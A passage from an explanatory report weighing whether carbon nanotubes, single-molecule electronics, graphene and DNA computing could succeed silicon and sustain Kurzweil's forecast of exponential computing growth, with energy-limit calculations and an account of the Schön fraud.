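| Transistors | 14,702 | 336 billion (Nvidia's Rubin) | 23 million times |
| Size | Features of about 1.5 micrometres | Gates of about 16 nanometres | About 90 times |
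| Clock speed | 10 kilohertz | Up to about 6 gigahertz (fastest desktop processors) | 600,000 times |

The gap is partly due to university equipment, since few academic laboratories can print features smaller than a micrometre over a whole chip. The comparison shows that much of the case for nanotubes rests on results nobody has yet obtained in a complete circuit, but it does not show that nanotubes are inherently slow.

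### Into commercial factories

In 2020 the MIT group moved its process to two commercial sites, one run by Analog Devices and one by SkyWater Technology, an American contract chipmaker. SciTechDaily reports that both used their existing silicon equipment. The researchers had to speed up the step in which tubes settle on the wafer. Mindy Bishop, a member of the group, said that a wafer could sit in a beaker for a week in the laboratory, but a company can't wait that long.

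The most important factory result so far came in December 2025, at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main conference on new transistors. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip that SkyWater had made on 200-millimetre wafers. It has silicon transistors at the bottom, with nanotube transistors and resistive memory (which stores a bit as a high or low resistance) above them. Making the upper layers never required more than 415 °C, according to the abstract, which is on a page misleadingly titled *Scalable Connectivity for Ising Machines* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025).

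The chip read data from memory four times as fast as a flat chip of the same area and did four times as much computing. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) also reports that simulated versions with more layers were up to 12 times better on AI tasks. The researchers project that future designs could improve energy-delay product by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

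The fourfold gain is real, and the chip was made on a commercial production line, which makes it much stronger evidence than another record transistor. But the gain came from putting memory close to logic. The abstract describes the nanotube transistors and their memory as only comparable in performance to the silicon equivalents. SkyWater also used its 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which are about two decades behind the leading edge. The chip is much better evidence for adding nanotubes as an extra layer on silicon than for replacing silicon with them.

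China has a commercial effort too. *Wafer-scale carbon-based CMOS PDK compatible with silicon-based VLSI design flow*, by Yin, Xu and colleagues, describes a design kit that lets engineers lay out nanotube circuits with standard chip software. The group includes a Beijing company, Hua Tan Yuan Xin Electronics, as well as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University.

### What happened to Nantero

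Kurzweil had better reason to expect Nantero's memory chip than any other nanotube product, because the company could already make it with standard equipment. In 2007 he expected a nanotube circuit to be on the market by 2008.

Nantero's early memory design used ribbons of nanotubes that bent down to touch an electrode and stayed there, held by the attraction between surfaces. Later versions used a thin tangle of tubes. One voltage pulse brought tubes into contact and lowered the resistance, and another separated them. Because the memory relied on whether tubes touched, it avoided the two hardest problems in nanotube logic, which are separating metallic tubes from semiconducting ones and lining the tubes up.

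Nantero's memory still missed its dates, starting with a mass-market release in 2008. Nantero licensed the design to other companies, and in 2016 the Japanese chipmaker Fujitsu Semiconductor announced that it would develop a product by the end of 2018. Ten years after that announcement, AI systems still use DRAM and flash for memory, and both became far cheaper and denser while Nantero was developing its alternative. Nantero's failure to displace them is a useful warning because it had little to do with metallic tubes. A new memory had to match the cost of products that manufacturers were already making in enormous quantities.

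### Progress against a moving target

Nanotube researchers have made steady progress. Between 2013 and 2019 they went from circuits with 178 transistors of one type to circuits with nearly 15,000 of both types, and by 2025 a commercial factory was making nanotube layers that worked alongside silicon and memory. Several problems that once looked fundamental, such as making stable n-type transistors, now have solutions that would work in a factory. Franklin and colleagues argue that the remaining parts of a superior transistor already exist separately and could soon be combined.

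Forecasts of when this would pay off have been poor. Peking University repeated a prediction that silicon would reach its limit by 2020 in an account of an earlier nanotube result. In 2019 Shulaker said nanotube products could be on shelves in as few as five years, according to TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*. The most advanced nanotube chips of 2025 and 2026 were still prototypes. The first nanotube transistor was made 28 years ago, and transistors took half that time to replace vacuum tubes in computers.

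Silicon has also kept improving. At the same 2025 meeting where the SkyWater chip appeared, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC presented a ring oscillator made of stacked silicon transistors. It had 101 stages, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). The nanotube version that followed seven months later had five.

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced a way to stack silicon transistors that would fit nearly 100 billion on a fingernail-sized chip, and said it expected at least another decade of improvement. IBM's claims are partly projections too. The working circuit it described was an inverter, and IO+'s *IBM unveils first sub-1-nanometer chip technology* (2026) puts production about five years away. The new design is only about twice as dense as the one IBM announced in 2021, well below the pace of Moore's law. This slower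 pace gives nanotube developers more time to catch up.

Atomically thin sheets are another candidate to replace silicon. In *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026), Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC, the research centre imec and the equipment maker ASML have built n-type and p-type transistors from such sheets. They used standard production tools and full-size 300-millimetre wafers, with gates 28 nanometres long and transistors 50 nanometres apart. About 94 percent of the devices worked, which is far too few for a processor. But the transistors are much smaller than those in any complete nanotube processor, and the companies involved could mass-produce them.

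Chipmakers who use sheets instead of nanotubes don't have to remove the metallic third of the tubes or line up the rest, but sheets are slower. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, charges enter a molybdenum disulfide channel at less than a tenth of the speed at which they enter a nanotube channel. If chipmakers mainly need a thin channel, sheets look like the safer choice. Nanotubes would be worth the extra work only if they stay fast in a dense, complete circuit.

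### What would count as a successor

A fair test would build the same processor core twice in a commercial factory, once with nanotubes and once with the best silicon on sale that year. To pass, the nanotube core would need millions of transistors packed at least as closely as those in the silicon core, and a clearly lower energy-delay product for the whole core, including its wiring. Several wafers in a row would have to give similar results.

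Passing that test would show that nanotubes can technically replace silicon. To continue Kurzweil's curve, they would also have to be cheaper per calculation, and to show this the factory would need to publish yields or sell the chips at a competitive price. No result so far comes close to this. The next IEDM opens in San Francisco on 12 December 2026, and its *Call for Papers* (2026) lists AI memory as a special focus. But even a larger stacked chip presented there would mostly be evidence that nanotubes can supplement silicon.

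### Where nanotubes may sell first

That additional role looks like the most likely large market. A nanotube layer above a silicon processor can be useful without outperforming the silicon, as long as it can control memory or move data and can be made at temperatures low enough to protect the wiring. The SkyWater chip already does this at an old generation of manufacturing. Other technologies compete for this role too. The memory company Kioxia presented stackable metal-oxide transistors at the 2025 meeting, and IBM's design bonds on a second layer of silicon.

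Nanotubes are well suited to radio. An amplifier needs far fewer transistors than a processor, tolerates more metallic tubes and benefits directly from nanotubes' speed. The best devices on rigid surfaces have reached 240 gigahertz. In *Flexible radiofrequency carbon nanotube transistors operating at frequencies above 100 GHz*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2025) report passing 100 gigahertz on a flexible surface, which could suit wearable electronics.

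Nanotubes are also promising for sensors because nearly every atom is on the surface, so stray molecules and charges change the current. This sensitivity is useful in a gas detector, though it causes problems in a processor. Liang's group has also connected its stacked circuits to a nanotube light sensor that responds to infrared wavelengths from 1,200 to 1,900 nanometres.

Printed nanotube circuits could control the pixels in a display. These transistors are tens of micrometres long and need nanotubes that are only about 99.9 percent pure, which suppliers can already provide. Franklin and colleagues are less hopeful about printed logic, because old-fashioned silicon chips are so cheap.

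Any of these products would give manufacturers customers while they learned to make better nanotubes, as hearing aids and radios did for early transistor makers. But radio chips, gas sensors and displays don't need billions of identical transistors 50 nanometres apart, so their sales could pay for cleaner tubes and better contacts and still leave the hardest part of making a processor unsolved.

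## What became of molecular electronics and graphene?

Besides nanotubes, Kurzweil in 2005 expected circuits that use single molecules as switches, and he thought chemists might one day make these circuits in flasks. Many molecules are smaller than any transistor, and chemists can make trillions of identical copies of a molecule at once, whereas nanotubes vary in diameter. But nobody has built even a simple processor from single-molecule switches.

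### A diode made of one molecule

In *Molecular rectifiers* (1974), Arieh Aviram and Mark Ratner calculated how a single organic molecule could act as a rectifier, or diode, which lets current through in only one direction. One end of the molecule was a donor, which gives up electrons easily, and the other was an acceptor, which takes them easily. A short insulating bridge separated them.

Electrons in a molecule can have only certain energies. In this design, the donor's highest filled level lies just below the energy of the electrons in the metal contacts, and the acceptor's lowest empty level lies just above it. A small forward voltage lines these levels up. Electrons then tunnel from one contact to the acceptor, across the bridge to the donor, and out to the other contact. A reverse voltage must be much higher to line up the levels.

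Experiments took decades to catch up. Molecular diodes are usually judged by their rectification ratio, the forward current divided by the reverse current at the same voltage. According to Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Rectification*, nobody reached a ratio of 100,000 until 2017. The best device in their review, a crystal one molecule thick, has a ratio of 500 million, but it needs 4 volts. Molecular Foundry's *One Step Closer to a Single Molecule Device* (2015) announced single-molecule diodes 50 times better than any before them, but the best ratio for a single molecule in the 2026 review is still only 6,400.

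Even a perfect diode would not be enough for a computer, because diodes have no gain. They can combine signals but can't restore one that has weakened. If each logic gate passed on 90 percent of the voltage it received, only 35 percent would be left after ten gates. Transistors avoid this by connecting each gate's output to the power supply, which restores the voltage. A molecular computer therefore needs either molecular transistors or silicon ones placed among the molecules.

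### A memory made of sliding rings

Memory cells don't need gain, since silicon transistors around the edge of the array can amplify their signals. This made memory a natural first goal for molecular electronics, and rotaxane was a leading candidate for the cells.

A rotaxane molecule has a ring threaded onto a barbell-shaped bar. A voltage moves the ring between two stations on the bar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Nano Memory* (2007). Electrons tunnel through the molecule more easily when the ring is at one station than at the other, so the ring's position sets the electrical resistance. Low resistance represents 1 and high resistance represents 0.

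James Heath's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) described the largest rotaxane circuit in *A 160-kilobit molecular electronic memory patterned at 10^(11) bits per square centimetre* (2007). The group made 400 parallel silicon wires, covered them with a single layer of rotaxane, and laid 400 titanium wires across the top. Each of the 160,000 crossings held several hundred molecules. The array was 13 micrometres across, about the size of a white blood cell.

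To write a 1, the group applied half the voltage to one wire and half, with the opposite polarity, to the wire crossing it. Only the molecules at the crossing received the full pulse of about 2 volts. A reversed pulse wrote a 0, and 0.2 volts was enough to read a bit without changing it.

The density works out at about 645 gigabits per square inch, more than six times the potential density that Kurzweil quoted for rotaxane memory in 2005. A DRAM cell of the time took up 37 times as much area.

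The performance was much less impressive. *Molecular Electronic Crossbar Memory Circuits*, a thesis chapter by one of the builders, reports tests on 128 bits. Each test contact touched two to four wires, so most of these "bits" were blocks of nine crossings. Only about a quarter worked, even though the group counted a bit as working if a 1 carried just 1.5 times as much current as a 0. Most failed after about six write-erase cycles, and none lasted more than ten.

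Each write took 0.2 seconds, and a stored 1 faded in about 90 minutes. Filling the array one crossing at a time would have taken almost nine hours, so the first bits would have faded long before the last ones were written. Counting only working bits, at the size the group tested, the array held about 2.8 billion bits per square centimetre, compared with about 2.5 billion for the DRAM of the time.

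The rotaxane was sturdier than it appears from these figures. Larger, isolated switches had survived more than 1,000 cycles, and nearly all of them worked. The group also showed that it could map the faulty bits and store data in the good ones, as Kurzweil had said molecular circuits would have to do. Heath said in Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* that the main goal had been to develop a technique for manufacturing at molecular dimensions, not to make a memory. Stacked silicon flash memory has since passed the chip's record density and now holds more than ten times as many bits per square centimetre.

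### The Schön fraud

Earlier, in autumn 2001, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, had reported a transistor made from a single layer of molecules, and then one made from a single molecule. For a few months he seemed to have solved the harder problem of making a transistor.

According to a Physics World report at the time, Schön's group let a film one molecule thick assemble itself on silicon, with a few conducting molecules scattered among insulating ones. In *Field-effect modulation of the conductance of single molecules* (2001), the group claimed that the gate could change the film's conductance more than a thousandfold. At low temperatures, the peak conductance supposedly came in fixed quantum steps, which the group took as a sign of current flowing through individual molecules.

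Many people took this as evidence that a new kind of computer was coming. *Jan Hendrik Schön* (2002), the citation for his award from Innovators Under 35, which honours young inventors, compared the performance of the transistors with that of the best silicon devices, which were hundreds of times larger. Kurzweil's website reported the work favourably the same year.

By 2001 Schön was publishing a paper every eight days, but other laboratories could not reproduce his results. *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) quotes the physicist Doug Natelson, who had tried: "Our devices just didn't act like their devices."

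Physicists then began to compare his graphs. Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002) reported that the final figures in the two transistor papers looked very similar, although the papers described different devices. Paul McEuen of Cornell University had found a similar curve in a third paper, with the scale changed by a factor of five.

Bell Labs appointed a committee of outside and in-house scientists. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases they examined and cleared all of Schön's co-authors. Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone. He had deleted almost all his raw data, and no working device was left to test.

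The committee still found data files embedded in drafts of Schön's papers. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes two curves in a paper on a superconducting plastic. They should have come from separate measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at one point. Bell Labs fired Schön and withdrew six US patent applications.

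The fraud removed the only evidence that a molecular transistor could match silicon, though it did not show that such transistors were impossible. In June 2002, McEuen's group at Cornell reported a genuine transistor based on a single cobalt atom, but it worked only near absolute zero.

### Why single molecules have not become logic chips

Identical molecules do not make identical devices, because each molecule also needs two contacts. In the simplest model, the chance that an electron of energy E gets through a molecule is

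T = Γ_L Γ_R / [(E − E₀)² + (Γ_L + Γ_R)²/4]

where E₀ is the energy of the molecule's nearest level, and Γ_L and Γ_R measure how strongly the left and right contacts connect to it. When E is far from E₀, halving the strength of both connections cuts the current to about a quarter. Moving the level from 0.5 to 0.6 electronvolts away cuts it by about 30 percent. A few atoms out of place at a contact can do either.

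Chemists have recently made great progress on this problem. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Metal‐Enhanced Charge Transport and its Mechanism in Atomically Precise Ruthenium Single‐Molecule Devices*, etched graphene electrodes with almost perfect edges and chemically bonded a molecule to both sides of the gap between them. Conductance varied by only about 1 percent between devices, compared with 37 percent when the group used a gold microscope tip. However, the group tested only five devices for each type of molecule, and the devices are wires, not switches. Between 70 and 76 percent of attempts produced a working device. At the higher rate, a logic gate that needed four working devices would work about a third of the time.

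Low current is harder to fix. Guo, Song and colleagues put the output of many single-molecule devices between a trillionth and a billionth of an amp. The time a device takes to charge a wire is roughly

t = CV / I

where C is the wire's capacitance, V the voltage and I the current. A wire one micrometre long has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-16 farads. Charging it to half a volt takes a nanotube carrying 10 microamps about 10 picoseconds. A molecule carrying a billionth of an amp needs 100 nanoseconds, which is 10,000 times as long.

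A layer of molecules carries more current than a single molecule, but it saves space only in thickness. *Enhanced gating efficiency in vertical mixed molecular transistors with deep orbital level* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a transistor whose channel is one molecule thick but about 5 micrometres wide. That width is roughly 300 times the gate length of a present-day silicon transistor.

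Kim and colleagues' results also show why gain is a problem. The gate acts on the molecules through a graphene electrode, which blocks part of the gate's electric field. The molecules began to conduct more easily at a certain voltage, and each volt on the gate shifted that threshold by only 0.24 volts. The transistor carried 11 to 20 times as much current when on as when off, whereas a logic transistor needs a ratio of many thousands.

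Molecules are also fragile. In Kim and colleagues' tests, layers with one kind of molecule broke down at about 1.3 volts, although mixing in a second, shorter molecule raised the limit to 2.4 volts. Current heats the junction, and metal atoms at the contacts can move. During manufacturing, chipmakers often process the wiring at around 400 °C, which would destroy many organic molecules. The Caltech group protected its rotaxane with titanium and kept the later steps to a minimum.

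The best single-molecule transistor so far does much better on some of these measures. In *Quantum interference enhances the performance of single-molecule transistors*, Chen, Grace and colleagues (2024) placed a zinc-porphyrin molecule between graphene electrodes. An electron can take two routes through the molecule, and at the right gate voltage the electron waves along the two routes cancel, which blocks the current. The on-current was more than 10,000 times the off-current, and switching was as sharp as the 60-millivolt limit allows. The transistor ran at just over 7 kilohertz and remained stable for more than 100,000 cycles, which take about 14 seconds at that speed.

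*High-performance Microelectronic-integratable Molecular Transistor*, a preprint, reports that layers of molecules reached a similar ratio, above 10,000, at up to 77 °C, about as hot as a working processor. More than 90 percent of the transistors worked, and they could perform logic operations. This is the most encouraging result for molecular logic because it combines a good ratio, a realistic temperature and a fairly high yield. However, a 90 percent yield would still leave 100 million faulty transistors in every billion.

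Some researchers still hope to beat silicon. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) reports that molecular devices could reach 1,000 times the density of silicon chips. That would require atomically precise assembly in three dimensions, which nobody can do on the scale of a chip. Most of the field's near-term aims are more modest. Guo, Song and colleagues suggest flexible sensors, connections to living tissue and brain-like computing, with molecular parts added to ordinary silicon circuits. *Molecular Electronics Meets Direct-Write Carbon Nanofabrication via Focused Electron-Beam-Induced Deposition (FEBID)* adds biodegradable electronics and sensors that detect single molecules to the list.

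### Graphene and the missing band gap

Graphene carries plenty of current, but a transistor made from it won't turn off completely because graphene has no band gap. Its lower and upper ranges of allowed electron energies meet at a point, so the gate can reduce the current but can't stop it. The on-current of an ordinary graphene transistor is often only about ten times the off-current.

Cutting graphene into a narrow ribbon opens a gap. An electron wave has to fit across the ribbon, much as a vibration has to fit on a guitar string, and this rules out the lowest energies. For a suitable ribbon W nanometres wide, simple theory gives a gap of about

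1.4 / W electronvolts

At room temperature, each 60 thousandths of an electronvolt of energy barrier cuts leakage about tenfold, and the barrier is at best half the band gap. The gap in a graphene ribbon 10 nanometres wide is therefore only large enough to cut leakage about fifteenfold. The gap in a 2-nanometre ribbon could cut it several hundred thousandfold, enough for logic.

The ribbon also has to be exactly the right width. In the simple theory, a third of the possible widths have no gap, for much the same reason that a third of nanotubes are metallic. One extra row of atoms can turn a good semiconductor into a useless one. Printing and etching can't control width that finely, and they leave rough edges that scatter electrons. Since 2010, chemists have instead linked small molecules on a gold surface into ribbons that are all the same number of atoms wide. This solves the purity problem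 of nanotubes, but most of the other problems remain, because engineers still have to lift the ribbons off the gold, line them up and attach contacts.

In January 2024 Walter de Heer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues in Atlanta and Tianjin reported a way to give graphene a band gap without cutting it into ribbons. Heating a silicon carbide crystal drives silicon off the surface, and the carbon left behind forms graphene. The first carbon layer bonds to the crystal underneath, which gives it a gap of about 0.6 electronvolts. By the same rule as before, this could cut leakage about 100,000-fold. Charges also moved through the layer more than three times as fast as through a pure silicon crystal in the same electric field.

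This is a real advance, but it doesn't fit easily into chipmaking. The graphene forms at well over 1,000 °C, so it can't grow on top of finished circuits, and silicon carbide wafers cost much more than silicon ones. High mobility also matters less in very short channels, where charges hardly scatter. When TSMC, imec and ASML built transistors from atomically thin sheets on full-size wafers in 2026, they used materials with a natural band gap instead of graphene.

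Graphene doesn't need a band gap to serve as wiring or contacts. Most of the best recent molecular devices use it for their contacts, because its atoms stay in place better than gold atoms do. *Low-Dimensional Materials for Future Transistors*, a 2026 review, predicts that very thin materials will bring the quickest gains in the wiring, contacts and insulating layers of silicon chips.

### Circuits from a flask

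DNA was the obvious material for circuits that assemble themselves, because a strand binds strongly only to a strand with a matching sequence. In 1994, Leonard Adleman of the University of Southern California used this property to compute, with strands encoding the problem and their reactions carrying out the steps.

DNA computing is far too slow for ordinary programs. *Beyond silicon*, an overview in Communications of the ACM from about 2007, gives a time of 100 to 1,000 seconds for a single element. At that speed, a program of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would take between 28 hours and 12 days. A 4-gigahertz processor could finish the same program in less than a millionth of a second.

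The usual argument for DNA computing is that trillions of strands can react at once. In 2005, Kurzweil gave a figure of 660 trillion calculations per second for two spoonfuls of liquid, far more than any single chip could do at the time. One Nvidia Rubin chip now does about 50 times as many, though its 4-bit operations are a different kind of calculation. DNA computing may still be useful inside a test tube or a living cell, where the input is a molecule and speed matters little.

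DNA could also serve as scaffolding for faster parts. *Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures* (2025) reports using DNA to assemble junctions around zinc-porphyrin, the molecule in Chen and colleagues' transistor. The researchers describe the method as high-yield and scalable, and as the first indication that DNA can reliably position single-molecule devices in large numbers. If other groups confirm this, it would be easier to put molecules in the right places, but the current would still be low.

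Errors limit how large a self-assembled structure can be. In 2019 a group that included Erik Winfree of Caltech used small DNA tiles that carry out simple algorithms as they join up, and reported fewer than one error in 3,000 tiles. That is excellent for chemistry, but at one error in 3,000, a structure with a billion tiles would contain more than 300,000 errors.

Self-assembly has produced working circuits when the parts can be large. In 2008 researchers at Philips and several universities let a single layer of organic molecules form the channels of hundreds of transistors, which together generated a 15-bit code. Current in these transistors runs sideways, from molecule to molecule, so the channels can be micrometres long and don't depend on any one molecule. The transistors are much slower than silicon ones.

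Chip factories use chemistry of this kind alongside printing. The best example is atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with a surface and stops once it has covered it. Repeating the cycle builds a film of very even thickness. Intel used this method for the hafnium-based insulator that fixed gate leakage in 2007. Chipmakers have also tested polymers that separate into regular stripes, which can sharpen lines that a printing machine has already drawn. Both methods still rely on printing to position the transistors, so chipmakers still need the expensive factory.

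DNA computing is no longer a serious candidate for general-purpose processors, and rotaxane was only ever a candidate for memory. Semiconducting graphene, graphene ribbons and layers of switching molecules are still possible, roughly in order of likelihood, because each could in principle provide a fast or very thin channel for ordinary CMOS logic. But nobody has reported a working computer made from any of these three, whereas a working nanotube computer was reported in 2013.

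## How many doublings could a successor add?

Even if engineers solved every manufacturing problem described so far, and nanotube chips cost no more to make than silicon ones, the new chips would be better only by some fixed factor, which could sustain exponential growth for only a limited time. An improvement of A times equals log₂ A doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives how long the growth could continue. The table uses 16 months, the doubling time on Kurzweil's newer chart.

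| Improvement | Factor | Doublings | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotube energy-delay product in Cao's model | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Highest projection that Franklin and colleagues cite | 7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| A tenfold better energy-delay product | 10 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| One hundred layers of transistors | 100 | 6.6 | 8.9 |

Kurzweil's 2001 formula requires about 25 doublings between 2025 and 2045, and even a steady rate of one every 16 months requires 15. A tenfold better transistor would provide 3.3 doublings.

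That generously assumes the whole improvement turns into price-performance. A tenfold gain in energy-delay product might mean a transistor that switches 3.2 times as fast and uses a little under a third of the energy. A chip that already gives off as much heat as its cooling allows can do more work only if each operation uses proportionally less energy. With these transistors, it would do 3.2 times as much work for the same money, which is 1.7 doublings, or a little over two years.

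### What a better transistor leaves unchanged

Nanotubes don't escape the 60-millivolt floor on switching. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the gate voltage needed for each tenfold change in current as

S = ln(10) × (k_B T / e) × (1 + C_b / C_g)

where k_B T is the thermal energy, e the charge of an electron, C_g the capacitance between gate and channel, and C_b the capacitance between the channel and the material beneath it. A perfect gate reduces the last bracket to 1, which leaves 60 millivolts at room temperature. Nothing else in the formula depends on the channel material. Tunnelling transistors, in which charges pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, can get below the floor in principle, though they usually carry much less current.

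The floor limits how far the supply voltage can fall. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews several estimates of the minimum. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but below about 0.2 volts circuits get so slow that the extra energy lost to leakage outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage down and 0.3 provides enough current.

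Nanotubes could help with the second part, because charges move faster in them. If 0.1 volts were enough to provide the current, the supply could fall from today's 0.7 volts or so to 0.3. That would cut switching energy by a factor of 5.4, or 2.4 doublings. A supply of 0.2 volts would give 3.6 doublings in total, and lowering the voltage further would add little.

Wires are the next problem, because a chip has to charge them as well as its transistors. On-chip wire has a capacitance of about 200 attofarads per micrometre (an attofarad is 10^-18 farads), and Ho and colleagues found that this figure did not improve between 2007 and 2022. They estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire to charge for each transistor, which comes to 48 attofarads. By Bharadwaj and colleagues' formula, a nanotube with a 10-nanometre channel adds at most 4 attofarads, so a transistor with five to ten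 tubes adds at most 20 to 40. If nanotube transistors had the same wiring, eliminating the energy needed to charge the transistors would save less than half of the total charging energy. A lower supply voltage is more valuable because it saves energy in the wires too.

The energy used by memory traffic is even harder to reduce with a better transistor. Ho and colleagues put a 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) and reading a single bit from DRAM at about 5,000 femtojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. If a program uses each number 530 times before fetching another, memory accounts for half the energy, so eliminating the energy used by arithmetic would add only one doubling. Putting memory directly above the logic, as the SkyWater chip does, shortens the wires between them and may save more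 energy than the nanotubes do.

### A hundred layers

A hundred layers of transistors would give 6.6 doublings in density. They would give no doublings in price-performance if each layer cost as much as the first. If every extra layer costs a fraction c of the first one, n layers provide

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

times as many transistors per dollar. With c at one tenth, a hundred layers give a factor of 9.2, or 3.2 doublings. Makers of flash memory keep c low by etching holes through many layers at once, which suits a regular grid of memory cells much better than it suits a processor.

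Stacking layers also concentrates heat. If every layer ran at the practical limit of about 100 watts per square centimetre, a hundred layers would give off 10,000 watts per square centimetre, more than the same area of the Sun's surface. The middle layers would be especially hard to cool, because the glass-like insulation between circuits conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon.

Running each layer at a hundredth of its normal speed would solve the problem, but the stack would then do no more work than a single layer. Slower circuits can also run at a lower voltage, which is why Kurzweil proposed in 2005 using many slow processors, as the brain does. This helps only as much as the lower voltage reduces the energy of each operation.

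IBM's stacked silicon transistors are a small example of the difficulty. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that they are up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 design. But they are also about twice as dense, so heat per square centimetre still rises by about 18 percent at the same clock speed.

Geometry also limits how much a third dimension can speed up a single task. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a signal can reach about t² processing units on a flat chip or t³ in a solid block. In that time, those units can do work proportional to at most t³ on a flat chip and t⁴ in a block. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, uses this to show that a task taking t steps in two dimensions needs at least about t^(3/4) in three. A task of 10,000 steps could shrink to 1,000 at best. Markov calls this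 "a significant but not dramatic speedup", and it requires an unlimited number of layers.

### Kurzweil's cubic inch

Kurzweil's claim about a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry comes from a calculation in a note to the 2005 book. He allows each transistor, with its wiring, a cube 10 nanometres on a side, so 1.6 × 10^19 of them fit in a cubic inch. He groups them into about a trillion computers of ten million transistors each. He assumes each computer does a trillion calculations per second (cps), based on Burke's terahertz limit, for a total of 10^24 cps.

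Kurzweil's figure of 100 million brains uses his lower estimate of 10^16 cps per brain. At 10^19 cps, enough to simulate every neuron, the cubic inch equals only 100,000 brains, as he acknowledges in the same note. In the 2001 essay, where he claimed a million brains, he put one brain at 2 × 10^16 cps.

Neither version includes the heat. If each calculation erased just one bit at the Landauer limit, the block would release

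10^24 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = 2,900 watts

The six faces of the cube have a total area of 39 square centimetres, so at 100 watts per square centimetre they could shed about 3,900 watts. On this very favourable assumption, the claim just about holds.

Real calculations need far more energy than the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues base their calculation on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers and has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. Each switch also needs much more than the Landauer energy to be reliable. The chance that thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/k_BT), which is one half at the Landauer limit. Reducing it to one in 10^20 takes 66 times as much energy.

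The table compares four levels of energy use. The H100's figure comes from its 16-bit arithmetic, assuming that energy use is proportional to the square of the number of bits.

| | Joules per 4-bit operation | Doublings beyond the H100 | Heat from the cubic inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 0 | 45 gigawatts |
| Ho and colleagues' central limit for CMOS | 2.1 × 10^-16 | 7.7 | 210 megawatts |
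| 30 switches at 3 × 10^-20 joules each, no wires | 9 × 10^-19 | 15.6 | 900 kilowatts |
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 24 | 2.9 kilowatts |

At the central limit for CMOS, a cubic inch that could shed 3,900 watts would reach about 1.8 × 10^19 cps. That equals 1,800 brains on Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's capacity, or about two on his higher one. But it is 55,000 times less than he said the device would reach, a shortfall of almost 16 doublings. Nanotubes might do somewhat better than this limit, but not close to 55,000 times better while they still have to erase bits and charge wires.

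### How much room is left

The central limit in the table is a statistical estimate. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as the energy per switch, the length of wire and the supply voltage. They drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. They estimate a 50 percent chance that progress will stop before CMOS becomes 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, so the range runs from about 41 to 1,040 times, or 5.4 to 10 doublings.

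Efficiency has recently doubled every two to three years. At that pace, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would use up the central estimate of 7.7 doublings between 2037 and 2045. Silicon may therefore keep improving until Kurzweil's date, but much more slowly than his forecast requires.

Adding the gain from nanotubes to the gain Ho and colleagues estimate would count much of it twice, even though they exclude nanotubes and other engineered nanomaterials. Their mid-range values already include a supply voltage of about 0.25 volts and wires a fifth of their present length. Chipmakers may use nanotubes to reach those values rather than to go far beyond them.

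These limits also restrict how far the cost of computing can fall. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for it would cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall elevenfold. If it were also 207 times as efficient, the cost would fall about 2,300-fold, which is about 11 doublings of computing per dollar. Cheaper electricity would add to that, but that gain wouldn't come from a better transistor material.

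Kurzweil's curve includes the price of the machine but not the electricity to run it. In his argument for 2045, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps. At the central CMOS limit, that machine would draw 21 gigawatts and cost about $2 million an hour to run. At the same limit, the 10^35 cps he expects the world to add in a year would need more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, it would need about 15 times as much energy as humanity now uses.

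In principle, physics allows far more computing than this. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated that an "ultimate laptop" weighing one kilogram could perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second, almost 120 doublings beyond a chip that does 10^15. It would have to convert all its mass into energy, like a thermonuclear explosion contained inside its case. Markov considers limits of this kind too loose to matter for practical computers. He also warns that a new technology's engineering problems may be signs of limits that nobody has identified yet, so some of the room in the table may not be usable.

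### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing is the main proposal for getting past the Landauer limit. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which pair produced it. The gate has discarded information, which releases heat. A reversible computer avoids this waste by never deleting data (Quanta Magazine, 2025), so it keeps enough information to run every step backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a machine can do any computation this way. It can calculate the answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its intermediate results.

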